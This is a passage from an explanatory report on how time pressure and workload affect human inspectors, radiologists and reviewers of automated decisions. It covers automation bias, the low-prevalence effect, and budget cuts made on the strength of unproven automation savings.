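*The effect of the incidence of defect on orange inspection time* (Pasternak, Lidror and Engel, 1989) places real inspectors somewhere in between, but many researchers think the random formula predicts inspectors' results best.

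As in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, extra time brings diminishing returns, so a manager who saw little harm from one cut in review time could badly underestimate the harm from the next. Cutting review time from 120 seconds to 60 lowers detection by 23 percentage points, and cutting it from 60 to 30 lowers detection by another 24 but saves only half as much time.

Pasternak and colleagues tested a version of the model in an Israeli packing house. They marked good, slightly defective and seriously defective oranges with fluorescent dye, then ran 188 batches of 1,000 past a team of four experienced inspectors, who did not know about the test. Afterwards, ultraviolet light showed which defective oranges the inspectors had let through.

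At the fastest speed, a batch took 3.6 minutes on average, or about a fifth of a second per orange. The inspectors removed 46 per cent of the seriously defective fruit and 14 per cent of the slightly defective fruit. At the slowest speed, when a batch took 13.9 minutes, they removed 72 and 38 per cent. Working at the fastest speed instead of the slowest reduced detection of serious defects by about a third, but of slight ones by nearly two-thirds. By the fitted formula, removing 72 per cent of the slightly defective fruit would have taken about 46 minutes per batch, though none of the tests ran that slowly.

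The same may be true when people review automated decisions. Reviewers in a hurry would still easily spot another tenant's documents in a file, but the first errors they missed would be ones like the cleaner's duplicate wages.

### Finding a fault and recognising it

An inspector can miss a fault by never looking at it, which is a search error, or by looking at it and judging it harmless, which is a decision error. More time mainly helps with search errors. Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger, in *Two-component model of security inspection*, describe a curve that rises with time and then levels off, because some faults remain unrecognisable however long a person looks. In simplified form:

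chance of detection = q × [1 − exp(−(t − s)/τ)]

Here q is the chance that the person recognises the fault once they have found it, and s is the time spent on anything other than searching, such as making and recording the decision.

If q is 80 per cent, s is ten seconds and τ is 60 seconds (all invented numbers), a person with two minutes detects 67 per cent of faults, a person with one minute 45 per cent, and a person with half a minute 23 per cent. Cutting the time from 60 seconds to 30 reduces detection by about half, because the other work still takes ten seconds and the search time falls from 50 seconds to 20. Even with unlimited time, the person would miss one fault in five, and reducing those misses requires training or better information.

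Ghylin and colleagues fitted the model to results from 416 airport screeners, who each judged 40 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a homemade bomb. On average, the fitted curves explained about 80 per cent of the variation in how correct detections built up over time.

Radiologists miss as many as 30 per cent of cancers, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*. Eye-tracking studies attribute more than a third of those misses to an incomplete search, in which the radiologist never looked directly at the area around the cancer. In many other cases, radiologists look at the abnormality but don't report it. They may have looked too briefly to recognise it or decided that it was normal tissue, so more time would prevent only some of these misses.

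### Why people miss rare faults

The model so far treats τ and q as fixed, but people also search differently when they expect to find nothing. When the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues lowered the share of images with a target from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, the share of targets people missed rose from 7 per cent to 30 per cent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

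In 10,000 images, those rates mean 350 misses among 5,000 targets in the first case and 30 misses among 100 targets in the second. Targets are 50 times rarer in the second case, but misses are only about 12 times rarer. If reviewers of automated decisions behave the same way, they will catch a smaller share of errors as the software becomes more accurate. Fewer errors would still get past them, but that number would fall proportionally less than the software's error rate.

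Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe a leading explanation for this effect that involves two thresholds. The quitting threshold is how long a person searches before deciding that nothing is there, and the identification threshold is how much evidence they need to call something a target. When targets are rare, people may give up sooner and also demand stronger evidence. If they give up sooner, allowing more time will not help unless they use it.

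Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes most of these misses to people stopping before they have looked at the target. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, studied people watching a continuously moving display, which had no separate images to give up on. They attribute the effect there to how strongly an item has to stand out before it draws attention. Caruso and colleagues emphasise stricter demands for evidence, and cite earlier work in which making people wait before answering reduced this bias.

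The effect of rarity also appears in hospitals. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a breast-screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work. The images were identical, so their difficulty cannot explain the difference, though the radiologists may also have been more careful because the session was special.

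Some signs of cancer are far rarer than cancer itself. About 0.5 per cent of screening mammograms show cancer, but fewer than 0.05 per cent show architectural distortion, a subtle change in the pattern of the breast tissue. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in the smartphone game Airport Scanner and found that players were very poor at detecting targets this rare. An unusual database fault at a benefits office could be similarly rare, even when wrong proposals in general are not.

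The effect doesn't appear in every task. The orange inspectors detected about the same share of defects whether 10 or 50 per cent of the fruit was defective, perhaps because even 10 per cent is high compared with the rate of cancer in screening. The effect can also depend on feedback. When targets are rare, people who are told after every answer whether they were right learn that "nothing there" is nearly always correct, and become reluctant to give any other answer. According to Caruso and colleagues, researchers who tested people on spotting road hazards and on matching unfamiliar faces found the effect only when they gave such feedback. Most reviewers don't get immediate feedback, so their bias may be weaker than in Wolfe's experiments. But the radiologists in the hospital study didn't get it either, and they still missed more cancers when cancer was rare.

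Planting extra targets can reduce misses. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked people to find a letter T among Ls. People missed fewer of the rare Ts when the researchers mixed in extra searches that contained known targets. With two rare targets, T and O, detection of each improved in line with how often that letter appeared in the planted searches. People did not inspect more letters than before, but their eyes went more readily to the planted target's features. An agency that planted files with the wrong tenant's name might therefore help its reviewers notice wrong names but not duplicate wages.

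### Five radiologists at double speed

Few experiments have changed how fast radiologists work. In one, five hospital radiologists read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, which are stacks of cross-sectional X-ray images. The researchers measured each radiologist's usual reading time, then had each one read 12 scans at that speed and another 12 of similar difficulty twice as fast.

The five radiologists made 6 major misses in 60 cases at normal speed (10 per cent) and 16 in 60 at double speed (about 27 per cent). Like the promoted patent examiners, each radiologist was compared with themselves.

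The experiment was small, however. Treating all 120 readings as independent gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase of about 3 to 30 percentage points. That range is too narrow, because the readings came from only five radiologists. Four of the five made more major misses at the faster speed and one made fewer. If speed made no difference and each radiologist were equally likely to do better or worse at the faster speed, at least four of the five would do worse about 19 per cent of the time.

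The change of pace was also sudden. A radiologist who had worked at the faster speed for months might have learned which images to skip, or might have tired and made even more mistakes. The experiment is therefore good evidence about a sudden, large increase in speed, but weaker evidence about a gradual increase of 10 per cent. ACR Bulletin (2020), the magazine of the American College of Radiology, calls the study limited but notes the researchers' observation that the radiologists did poorly when reading faster than their own baseline.

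### Why longer readings can contain more errors

Ivanovic and colleagues seem to have found the opposite at a large academic hospital. Their study of neuroradiologists, who read brain and spine scans, covered January 2014 to March 2020. They matched each scan on which a colleague had later found an error with, where possible, two error-free scans of the same type read by the same radiologist. Medical Xpress' *Diagnostic errors in neuroradiology* (2023) reports that errors were associated with longer reading times (odds ratio 1.18), busier shifts (1.27) and weekend work (1.69). The size of the first two ratios depends on the units used for reading time and shift volume.

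Radiologists take longer on hard scans and also make more errors on them, so a link between longer readings and errors does not mean that radiologists should read faster. In the search model, a radiologist might spend 60 seconds on a simple scan where τ is 30 seconds, and find 86 per cent of the abnormalities. The same radiologist might spend 120 seconds on a difficult scan where τ is 100 seconds, and find 70 per cent. The longer reading has the lower detection rate, but cutting it to 60 seconds would reduce that rate to 45 per cent.

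This is confounding, in which a third factor, here the difficulty of the scan, affects both the reading time and the chance of an error. The matching in Ivanovic's study removed differences between radiologists and between types of scan, but two brain scans of the same type can still differ greatly in difficulty. Reading time was also measured roughly, from the completion of one report to the completion of the next, so it included phone calls and other interruptions, which could themselves lead to errors.

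The same confounding can mislead an agency that checks its own records. If reviewers at the housing agency spend the most time on complicated files, those files will probably also have the most mistakes, and a manager may wrongly conclude that the extra time doesn't help.

### Counting errors on busy shifts

*Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy*, by Hanna and colleagues, is the largest study of radiologists' workload and covers 2,922,377 examinations from 2015 at a company whose radiologists read scans remotely. It reports 4,294 major discrepancies, cases in which a later check found a serious disagreement with the first reading. Shifts with a major discrepancy averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts.

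This comparison seems to show that busy radiologists make more mistakes per scan, but a busy shift also has more opportunities for a mistake. If every scan has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error, a shift with 100 scans is about five times as likely to contain one as a shift with 20. Shifts with errors will then be busier on average even if workload has no effect on accuracy. For rare errors, the expected average can be calculated:

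average volume of shifts with an error ≈ mean + variance ÷ mean

Hanna and colleagues report a mean of 67.6 examinations and a standard deviation of 60.24. Adding the squared standard deviation divided by the mean to the mean gives about 121, slightly more than the 119 they observed. A constant error rate per scan would produce nearly the same difference, so these averages alone are not evidence that heavy workloads made individual readings worse.

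The study's evidence on tiredness is stronger. Errors occurred nine hours into a shift on average and peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours. That could partly reflect when the scans arrived, but another study found a similar pattern. *Fatigue in radiology* describes research by Ruutiainen and colleagues on ten trainee radiologists working shifts of more than ten hours. Major discrepancies affected 2 per cent of their reports in the last two hours of a shift and 1 per cent earlier.

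Ivanovic and colleagues avoided the problem of counting whole shifts in a second analysis of the neuroradiology data. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, divided the errors found by the number of scans read:

| Scans read during the shift | Errors found per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|
| 19 or fewer | 1.34 |
| 20 to 28 | 1.88 |
| 29 or more | 2.60 |

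When the same data were split more finely, the rate reached 3.03 on shifts with 67 to 90 scans. It was 2.07 on shifts with 91 or more, but there were too few of those shifts to give a reliable figure.

The paper overstates the contrast. It says the rate at 67 to 90 scans was 226 per cent higher than at 19 or fewer, but 3.03 is 2.26 times 1.34, an increase of 126 per cent. It also says that limiting shifts to 19 scans could reduce errors by 57 per cent, but the fall from the overall rate of 2.36 to 1.34 would be 43 per cent.

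Ivanovic and colleagues chose the boundaries between the groups by searching for the most statistically significant split, a method that tends to exaggerate differences. They did not adjust for other causes of error in this analysis. Weekend shifts, for example, ran for 9 to 12 hours, and their earlier study had linked weekends to more errors. Busy shifts may also contain more simple scans, which would make the true effect of workload larger than it looks. Based on their earlier work, they argue that shift volume matters more than a radiologist's experience, the involvement of trainees or the emergency setting.

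The data support the view that busier shifts have higher error rates, but they don't establish a precise safe number of scans per shift. That number matters a great deal in practice, because a department that averages 38 scans per shift would need twice as many shifts to bring the average down to 19.

### Hospitals where the link was unclear

Recent studies from other hospitals are less consistent. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, examined 8,338 emergency reports at a Shanghai hospital where senior radiologists check every junior radiologist's report. Seniors made significant corrections to 28.9 per cent of reports from the early part of the day shift and 22.2 per cent from the later part. The share also fell during the night shift, from 22.9 to 19.0 per cent, whereas it should have risen if tiredness were the main cause of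 errors.

The hourly workload fell too, from 30 reports to 24 during the day and from 30 to 10 at night. The lighter workload may have outweighed the effect of tiredness. But Wu and colleagues measured corrections by senior radiologists, and a senior who is tired at five in the morning may correct fewer reports because they notice fewer mistakes. Correction rates varied far more between individual junior radiologists than between parts of a shift. Seniors corrected 4 per cent of one junior's night reports and 50 per cent of another's.

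*Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy* (Brown, Burck and Neep, 2024) found no significant link between radiographers' workload and their accuracy at an Australian hospital. The radiographers, who take X-rays, also wrote brief comments telling emergency doctors whether an image showed an injury. The researchers compared 1,152 of these comments with the radiologists' final reports. Accuracy was always below 85 per cent in hours with more than seven examinations, but the overall trend was weak enough to be due to chance.

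This is poor evidence that individual workload is harmless. Brown and colleagues measured examinations per hour for the whole department, which had one radiographer at night, two during the day and three in the evening. The department's workload rose by nearly half from one shift to the next, so each radiographer on the busier shifts probably had less to do than the one alone at night. Missing and "unsure" comments also counted as failures in the accuracy figure, so it is hard to tell whether busy radiographers judged images less well or skipped more comments.

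Evidence on night work is similarly mixed. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, a review from November 2025, cites major discrepancy rates of 0.13 per cent by day and 0.14 per cent overnight for X-rays, ultrasound and CT. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, which are more complex, the rates were 0.15 per cent by day and 0.23 per cent overnight. The first difference is so small that only a very large study could detect it.

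These percentages also depend heavily on how thoroughly reviewers look for errors and what they count as one. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* found that senior doctors at one hospital disagreed with 14.5 per cent of 993 overnight reports by trainees, and that 5.6 per cent of the reports contained a discrepancy that would have changed the patient's treatment. That is nearly 40 times the rate that Hanna and colleagues found at the remote-reading company. Trainees presumably make more mistakes, but probably not 40 times as many. An organisation cannot find a safe workload by comparing its error rate with another's unless both look for errors in the same way.

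### Half a second per image

The lack of an agreed safe reading speed became an issue in a Florida lawsuit. A 64-year-old man who took blood thinners hit his head on a filing cabinet, and a radiologist allegedly failed to report bleeding around his brain. The hospital sent him home, and he later died. According to ACR Bulletin, the plaintiff's lawyer obtained a record of the radiologist's keystrokes, which showed that the radiologist spent 6 minutes and 27 seconds on 691 images, or just over half a second on each. The lawyer used this to argue that the radiologist had been lax and to negotiate a larger settlement. The initial parties settled for $2 million, so no jury decided whether the reading was too fast.

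Michael Raskin, a radiologist and lawyer who analysed the case for ACR Bulletin, argues that half a second per image is a misleading measure. Radiologists scroll through a CT scan much as they would watch a film, looking for anything that changes or stands out. Many of the images show the same part of the body from another angle. A computer can also divide the same scan into slices one millimetre thick instead of five, which produces five times as many images without giving the radiologist five times as much to find. Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim is different because every claim was a separate decision about a patient.

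Other radiologists defend the speed with a calculation from typical workloads. A radiologist who reads 34 abdominal CT scans in a seven-hour day, with 679 images in each, has 1.1 seconds per image. If phone calls, meetings and breaks take 90 minutes, that falls to 0.86 seconds. These radiologists conclude that less than a second per image is the current standard of care and cannot be negligent in itself. This is a reasonable defence for one doctor in court, but the calculation doesn't measure how many findings radiologists miss at that speed. The usual speed may also reflect a shortage of time across the profession. At a hospital studied in *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours*, the on-call workload quadrupled in 15 years while the number of radiologists on call stayed the same.

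Those who make this calculation also oppose mandatory limits on speed and workload for now. They accept that accuracy must suffer at some point, but say that nobody knows where, and that it varies with the scan and the reader. Radiologists can recognise an obvious cancer on a chest X-ray in a quarter of a second, but may miss a subtle one even with unlimited time. Slower reading could add errors, because observations that trainees make late in a search are more often false alarms than real findings. A limit might also leave scans unread, or lengthen the working day so that tired radiologists do part of the reading.

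The evidence does not support one reading time for every image or one scan limit for every radiologist. This uncertainty is a reason for caution when a hospital wants to raise workloads, because a manager who adds ten scans to a radiologist's daily list can't know whether the radiologist will still read accurately. Some fields have set limits without settling the question, such as the daily caps on slides in cervical screening. Trials of AI-supported mammography have instead tried to reduce the amount of reading.

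### Fast readers and hurried readers

Some radiologists are fast and accurate, and some slow ones are no more accurate than their colleagues. Opponents of limits use this as evidence against a simple link between speed and error. It is compatible with a strong link for each individual, as an example with two readers shows. One is an expert who needs 40 seconds on average to find a certain abnormality, and the other needs 80. Each chooses a comfortable pace:

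| | Average search time (τ) | Time at own pace | Detection at own pace | Detection at half that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster reader | 40 seconds | 60 seconds | 78% | 53% |
| Slower reader | 80 seconds | 120 seconds | 78% | 53% |

Working at their own pace, the two readers detect the same share of these abnormalities, so a hospital that compared them would find no relation between speed and accuracy. A manager might then ask the slower reader to match the faster one. At 60 seconds, the slower reader would miss 47 per cent instead of 22 per cent.

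The experiment with five radiologists measured what happens when the same person reads faster than usual, while a ranking of staff by speed only compares different people. Pushing people beyond their own pace is therefore riskier than the records of naturally fast readers suggest. Productivity dashboards like Cigna's encourage people to overlook this risk, because they show slower doctors how quickly their colleagues work, but not whether the slower doctors could match that speed without missing more.

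Researchers could measure how speed affects each radiologist's accuracy by testing the same person at several speeds on scans with known findings. Some opponents of general limits propose this and want to use the results to match each radiologist with a suitable caseload. The study would need many more readers than the five in the existing experiment, from several hospitals and specialties. It would also have to include rare and subtle findings, which people probably miss first when they hurry.

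Training can make people faster without giving them less time. In the airport study, 82 of the screeners had completed an average of 88 twenty-minute sessions, or about 29 hours, on a program that taught them to recognise threats in X-ray images. They correctly identified a bomb in 5.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for untrained screeners, and were also much better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones. Ghylin and colleagues compared two groups and did not test the same people before and after training, so other differences may have contributed. The trained screeners were no quicker than the untrained ones when they raised a false alarm, and they still took 8.4 seconds on average to clear a harmless bag. A manager who limited them to 5.7 seconds per bag would have cut short most of their searches of harmless bags, which make up nearly all the bags at a real airport.

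## Time pressure when the reviewer starts from a machine's answer

A reviewer of automated decisions, unlike the airport screeners and most of the radiologists, opens a file that already contains an answer. Accepting that answer is quicker than overriding it, and seeing it also affects what the reviewer looks for. A reviewer who sees "Undeclared income: 1,150 euros" at the top of the cleaner's file will probably look for signs of extra earnings, and may never ask whether the database counted the same wages twice.

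### Automation bias and anchoring

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias causes. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the software didn't flag it, and errors of commission when they adopt a wrong answer it proposed. A strict test for automation bias counts only cases in which a person got the answer right alone and then changed it to match a wrong suggestion. In earlier medical studies, this happened in 6 to 11 per cent of cases.

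Anchoring is a related tendency to stay too close to the first number or answer one sees. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, explain it as a trade-off between accuracy and time. Moving away from the first answer takes effort, so people stop once they reach something plausible. If this is right, reviewers with less time will stop closer to the software's answer.

### The first timed experiments

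Rastogi and colleagues tested this idea with 47 online workers, who used ten facts about a student to predict whether the student would pass a class. The workers practised on 15 cases and then judged 36 more, each with an AI prediction beside it. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case. The researchers told them that the AI was 85 per cent accurate, but only 58 per cent of the predictions they then saw were right.

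In eight cases the researchers had reversed a correct prediction, and the workers knew enough to notice. They rejected 48 per cent of these false predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. The size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.5 to 27 percentage points for the extra 15 seconds. In the other 28 cases, workers rejected only about 10 per cent of the predictions at every time limit. A quarter of those predictions were also wrong, but the workers lacked the knowledge to recognise the errors, so extra time did not help.

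*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) used longer puzzles. Its 316 online participants spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an inferior one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. The best medicine scored one point and an inferior one half a point. About half of the participants saw a timer with a recommended time of 60 seconds per alien. In the table, the first figure is for people without the timer and the second for people with it.

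| AI advice | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Matched poor advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Shown with the puzzle | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Shown after a first answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

When the advice came with the puzzle, people with the timer worked almost twice as fast as those without it and scored nearly as well. But when the advice was poor, they matched the AI's answer far more often. Since 40 per cent of the advice was poor, they took about seven more bad answers from the AI in every hundred puzzles. A manager who tracked only speed and average accuracy would have missed this increase.

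An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 159 people, alternated between timed and untimed five-minute blocks. Agreement with poor advice rose only from 51 to 56 per cent under time pressure, a difference that could be due to chance. One likely reason for the small rise is that people who had worked against the timer kept up the faster pace after it disappeared. Reviewers might likewise keep rushing after a busy month's backlog clears, though this experiment lasted only 20 minutes.

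The effect of time pressure also depends on when the advice arrives. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, let people answer first and then showed them the AI's suggestion. People with more time to reconsider were more likely to follow the AI, which seems to be the opposite of what Rastogi and colleagues found. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, suggest that people in a hurry stay close to whichever answer came first, whether it was the software's or their own. Reviewers usually see the software's answer first, so time pressure makes them more likely to stay close to it.

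### Trained staff under a countdown

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The participants did this first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. For half of the images they had a ten-second countdown. One type of DNA test needs at least 25 per cent tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the correct side of that threshold.

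The AI reduced the typical error in staff's estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But staff abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one more often (38 of the 560 aided estimates) than they corrected a mistake with the AI's help (29).

Staff abandoned a correct answer equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times in 280 estimates in each case. But the wrong estimates they switched to were further from the truth under the countdown, off by 27.8 points instead of 19.4. Staff also moved closer to the AI's estimates in general. On a scale from 0 (keeping one's own estimate) to 1 (adopting the AI's), the average rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under the countdown.

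With only 19 cases in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on frequency. The overall rate of 7 per cent also understates how often staff gave way to bad advice, because it is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right. But some of the 38 changes may be ordinary inconsistency, since nobody judged the images a second time without the AI. In their 2026 analysis, Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced staff relied less on the AI.

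A machine's advice can help experts who are short of time. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians a limited time to decide whether patients in 12 simulated emergencies needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians decided correctly more often with an AI summary and recommendation than without AI support, even though some of the recommendations were wrong. The summary alone didn't significantly improve their decisions. All the clinicians worked under a time limit, so the experiment doesn't show how the limit affected their decisions.

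### When hurrying raises accuracy

Time pressure can improve results if the tool is reliable enough. In some older laboratory experiments, people with plenty of time too often ignored advice from a highly reliable tool. When they had to hurry, they followed it more and did better, but hurrying made people with an unreliable tool do worse.

A formula adapted from Rastogi and colleagues shows why:

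accuracy = a × k + (1 − a) × w

Here a is the share of proposals that are right, k is the share of right proposals that reviewers accept, and w is the share of wrong ones that they correct. Suppose unhurried reviewers accept 92 per cent of the right proposals and correct 60 per cent of the wrong ones, while rushed reviewers accept 98 per cent and correct 30 per cent.

| | Unhurried | Rushed |
|---|---|---|
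| Tool right 95% of the time | 90.4% | 94.6% |
| Tool right 70% of the time | 82.4% | 77.6% |

With the better tool, rushing reviewers raises accuracy by about four points because they overrule fewer correct proposals. But they also catch half as many errors, so tenants whose support the software wrongly stopped are worse off, which an overall accuracy figure would not show.

Even the rushed reviewers do slightly worse than the better tool would alone. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, found a much larger gap. They asked 129 lay participants whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, and each pair disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw the decision of a facial recognition system that was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 65.3 to 78.9 per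 cent on average, which was still lower than if they had accepted every decision. The system helped most after the two-second views.

On the pairs the system got wrong, its advice reduced participants' accuracy by 44 per cent of its starting level after two-second views, 45 per cent after five seconds and 31 per cent after ten. The differences between the time limits could be due to chance, because the system made only two errors at each. The newer experiments therefore support the older finding that hurried people rely more on a tool, but they do not show whether hurried people accept its errors more often.

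Automated aids don't always offset time pressure. In the experiment in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, people judged 90.4 per cent of bags correctly under low time pressure and 83.7 per cent under high time pressure. The drop was mostly due to missed targets. People did slightly worse with an automated aid (86.3 per cent) than without one (88.3 per cent).

### What a countdown leaves out

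Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists in practice have a volume of specimens to get through rather than a time limit on each one. Under a quota, a reviewer can save time on easy cases and spend it on a hard one, which could make a quota less harmful than a timer. But quotas apply all year, and staff at Cigna and naviHealth described risks to their bonuses or jobs. Swaroop and colleagues, by contrast, offered only a three-dollar bonus to the best performer in each group.

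Participants in the experiments could also reject the AI's answer simply by choosing another option, without writing a justification or waiting for a supervisor's signature. The experiments may therefore understate how strongly a proposal influences reviewers when overrides take far longer than approvals. They could also exaggerate that influence, because lay participants may be easier to mislead than specialists, and Rastogi and colleagues deliberately overstated their AI's accuracy.

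### Checking less without noticing

In the pathology experiment, staff relied more on the AI under a countdown but were almost as confident as they were without it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports average confidence of 3.63 on a five-point scale with the countdown and 3.65 without it. Hasty review would be less dangerous if people became less sure of themselves as they checked less.

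For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI. The users said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or when the tool had done well so far. Some did this deliberately, but others realised only later, for example when an article the AI had cited turned out not to exist. One described what could happen when they were very busy: "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly."

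The researchers then watched 36 people with Python skills use an AI coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants fixed this mistake in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants went beyond the compulsory automatic checks, but in 23 they did only something generic, such as running the supplied example again. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but did not. The supplied example did not reveal this, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. In five tasks, participants produced a result that exposed the mistake but did not recognise what it meant.

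Participants had some sense of how thoroughly they had checked, rating their thoroughness at 4.14 out of five when they caught the mistake and 3.49 when they missed it. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. This difference is weak evidence that more time would have helped them catch the mistakes they missed, because the researchers did not vary the time available and fixing a mistake also takes time.

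### Explanations and warnings

Organisations often try to prevent automation bias by having the software explain its proposals. The AI in the alien puzzles gave a reason for every recommendation, yet people with a timer still copied more of its poor advice than people without one. An explanation helps only if the reviewer reads it and checks it against the file, which leaves less time to examine the file itself.

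The search model for airport screeners can illustrate how time spent reading an explanation reduces detection. In the invented example, a screener with one minute found 45 per cent of faults. If reading an explanation takes 15 seconds of that minute and does not speed up the search, detection falls to 35 per cent. To keep detection at 45 per cent, the explanation would have to cut the average search time from 60 seconds to 42.

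Some explanations do save that much. The tool that helped law students check debt files with more speed and accuracy cited the relevant passages, so the students had less to search. If the housing agency's software only repeated the two income figures, reviewers would have more to read and no reason to open page nine. Mastrianni and colleagues report that explanations reduced over-reliance in some earlier studies and increased it in others. Explanations may work better when a task is difficult or the reward is high, because reading them is then worth the effort, but a quota that counts only closed cases doesn't reward that effort.

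A general warning about a system's limits is quick to read, but a reviewer who takes it seriously has to check every case because it doesn't identify which ones to doubt. Hua and colleagues told participants that the system would be right 92.3 per cent of the time, and Dissanayake and colleagues told theirs that the automatic checks covered only basic functions. Participants in both experiments still missed many errors.

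Reviewers may do better if they give their own answer before seeing the software's, but this takes longer. Among people with a timer in the alien experiment, those who answered first matched 44 per cent of the poor advice, compared with 59 per cent for those who saw the advice from the start. They also took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41, so a team that worked this way would need about a third more time for the same caseload.

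### Why a better tool leaves harder errors

As software improves, reviewers have to do more checking to find each error. If a full check takes 12 minutes and 5 per cent of proposals are wrong, a reviewer will see one wrong proposal for every four hours of checking. At 0.5 per cent, a reviewer will see one every 40 hours. People also tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as the mammography study found. The remaining errors are probably subtler, because developers can fix the obvious ones first.

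A run of correct answers also makes people less watchful. When a coding task with a hidden mistake came straight after one where the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed the mistake in 12 of 24 cases. When a task without mistakes came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true drop could be much smaller.

Suppose a better tool cuts the share of wrong proposals from 5 to 0.5 per cent, but reviewers catch only 30 per cent of those errors, down from 60. In 1,000 cases, missed errors drop from 20 to 3.5. But reviewers catch only 1.5 errors instead of 30, so they add little protection while the tool works well.

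Reviewers would be needed most if the tool suddenly got worse, for instance because the wage database began sending duplicate entries. If the error rate returned to 5 per cent and reviewers still detected only 30 per cent of errors, they would miss 35 errors in every 1,000 cases, compared with 20 before the tool improved. Reviewers who had lost practice might take a long time to recover their earlier detection rate, and a tight time budget would limit how many proposals they could override even after they noticed the problem.

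## Automation savings booked into budgets before the tools are proven

Researchers set the time limits in the countdown experiments, but at an agency or an insurer, the time people have to check a machine's answer often depends on the budget. That budget may include labour savings from a new tool that nobody has yet used on ordinary cases. The housing agency lost two of its eight reviewers this way.

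### From minutes to money

Say the agency tries out a tool that summarises each file. Two reviewers use it for four weeks, mostly on short files, and it saves them 1.75 of the seven minutes they spend on each case. The business case, the document that justifies buying the tool, applies this saving to all 480 daily proposals, which gives 14 hours a day. A reviewer has seven hours a day for casework, so the 14 hours are counted as two posts, or €120,000 a year if each post costs €60,000.

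The finance office deducts the €120,000 from the agency's baseline, the amount the agency receives each year unless someone decides otherwise. The city council spends the money on something else, such as road repairs. The tool goes live some months later, and nobody knows until then how much time it saves on a fourteen-page file with conflicting payslips.

If the tool saves less than the business case promised, the agency has to make up the difference. It could ask for the money back, but the council has already spent it. It could let a backlog grow, but tenants and councillors would soon notice. Or, without needing anyone's permission, it could have six reviewers clear the same 480 proposals a day by spending less time on each.

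### Why hours saved in a pilot are not posts saved

A pilot on short files is weak evidence of how well a tool will handle long ones. If the tool helps with only 60 per cent of the agency's ordinary files, or 288 a day, the daily saving drops from 14 hours to 8.4. If reviewers also need half a minute to check each summary against the file, that takes 2.4 hours a day and reduces the saving to six.

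Those six hours are spread across eight people, who each gain 45 minutes a day in pieces of about a minute. To cut its payroll with that time, the agency would have to give one person's cases to the others. But six hours is less than one reviewer's working day, so it doesn't free a full post.

A less obvious mistake is to compare the saving with the wrong number. The business case divided 1.75 minutes by the seven that reviewers currently have, and concluded that the agency needed a quarter fewer reviewers. But substantive review takes twelve minutes. If the agency wants to keep its coverage (the share of the necessary review time that it actually has) from falling, the limit is:

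largest share of posts it can cut = minutes saved per case ÷ minutes a substantive review needs

Saving 1.75 minutes out of twelve allows the agency to cut about 15 per cent of its eight posts, or just over one. The table shows how coverage changes from its starting level of 58 per cent.

| Time the tool saves | Coverage with eight reviewers | Coverage with six reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 44% |
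| 6 hours a day | 62% | 47% |
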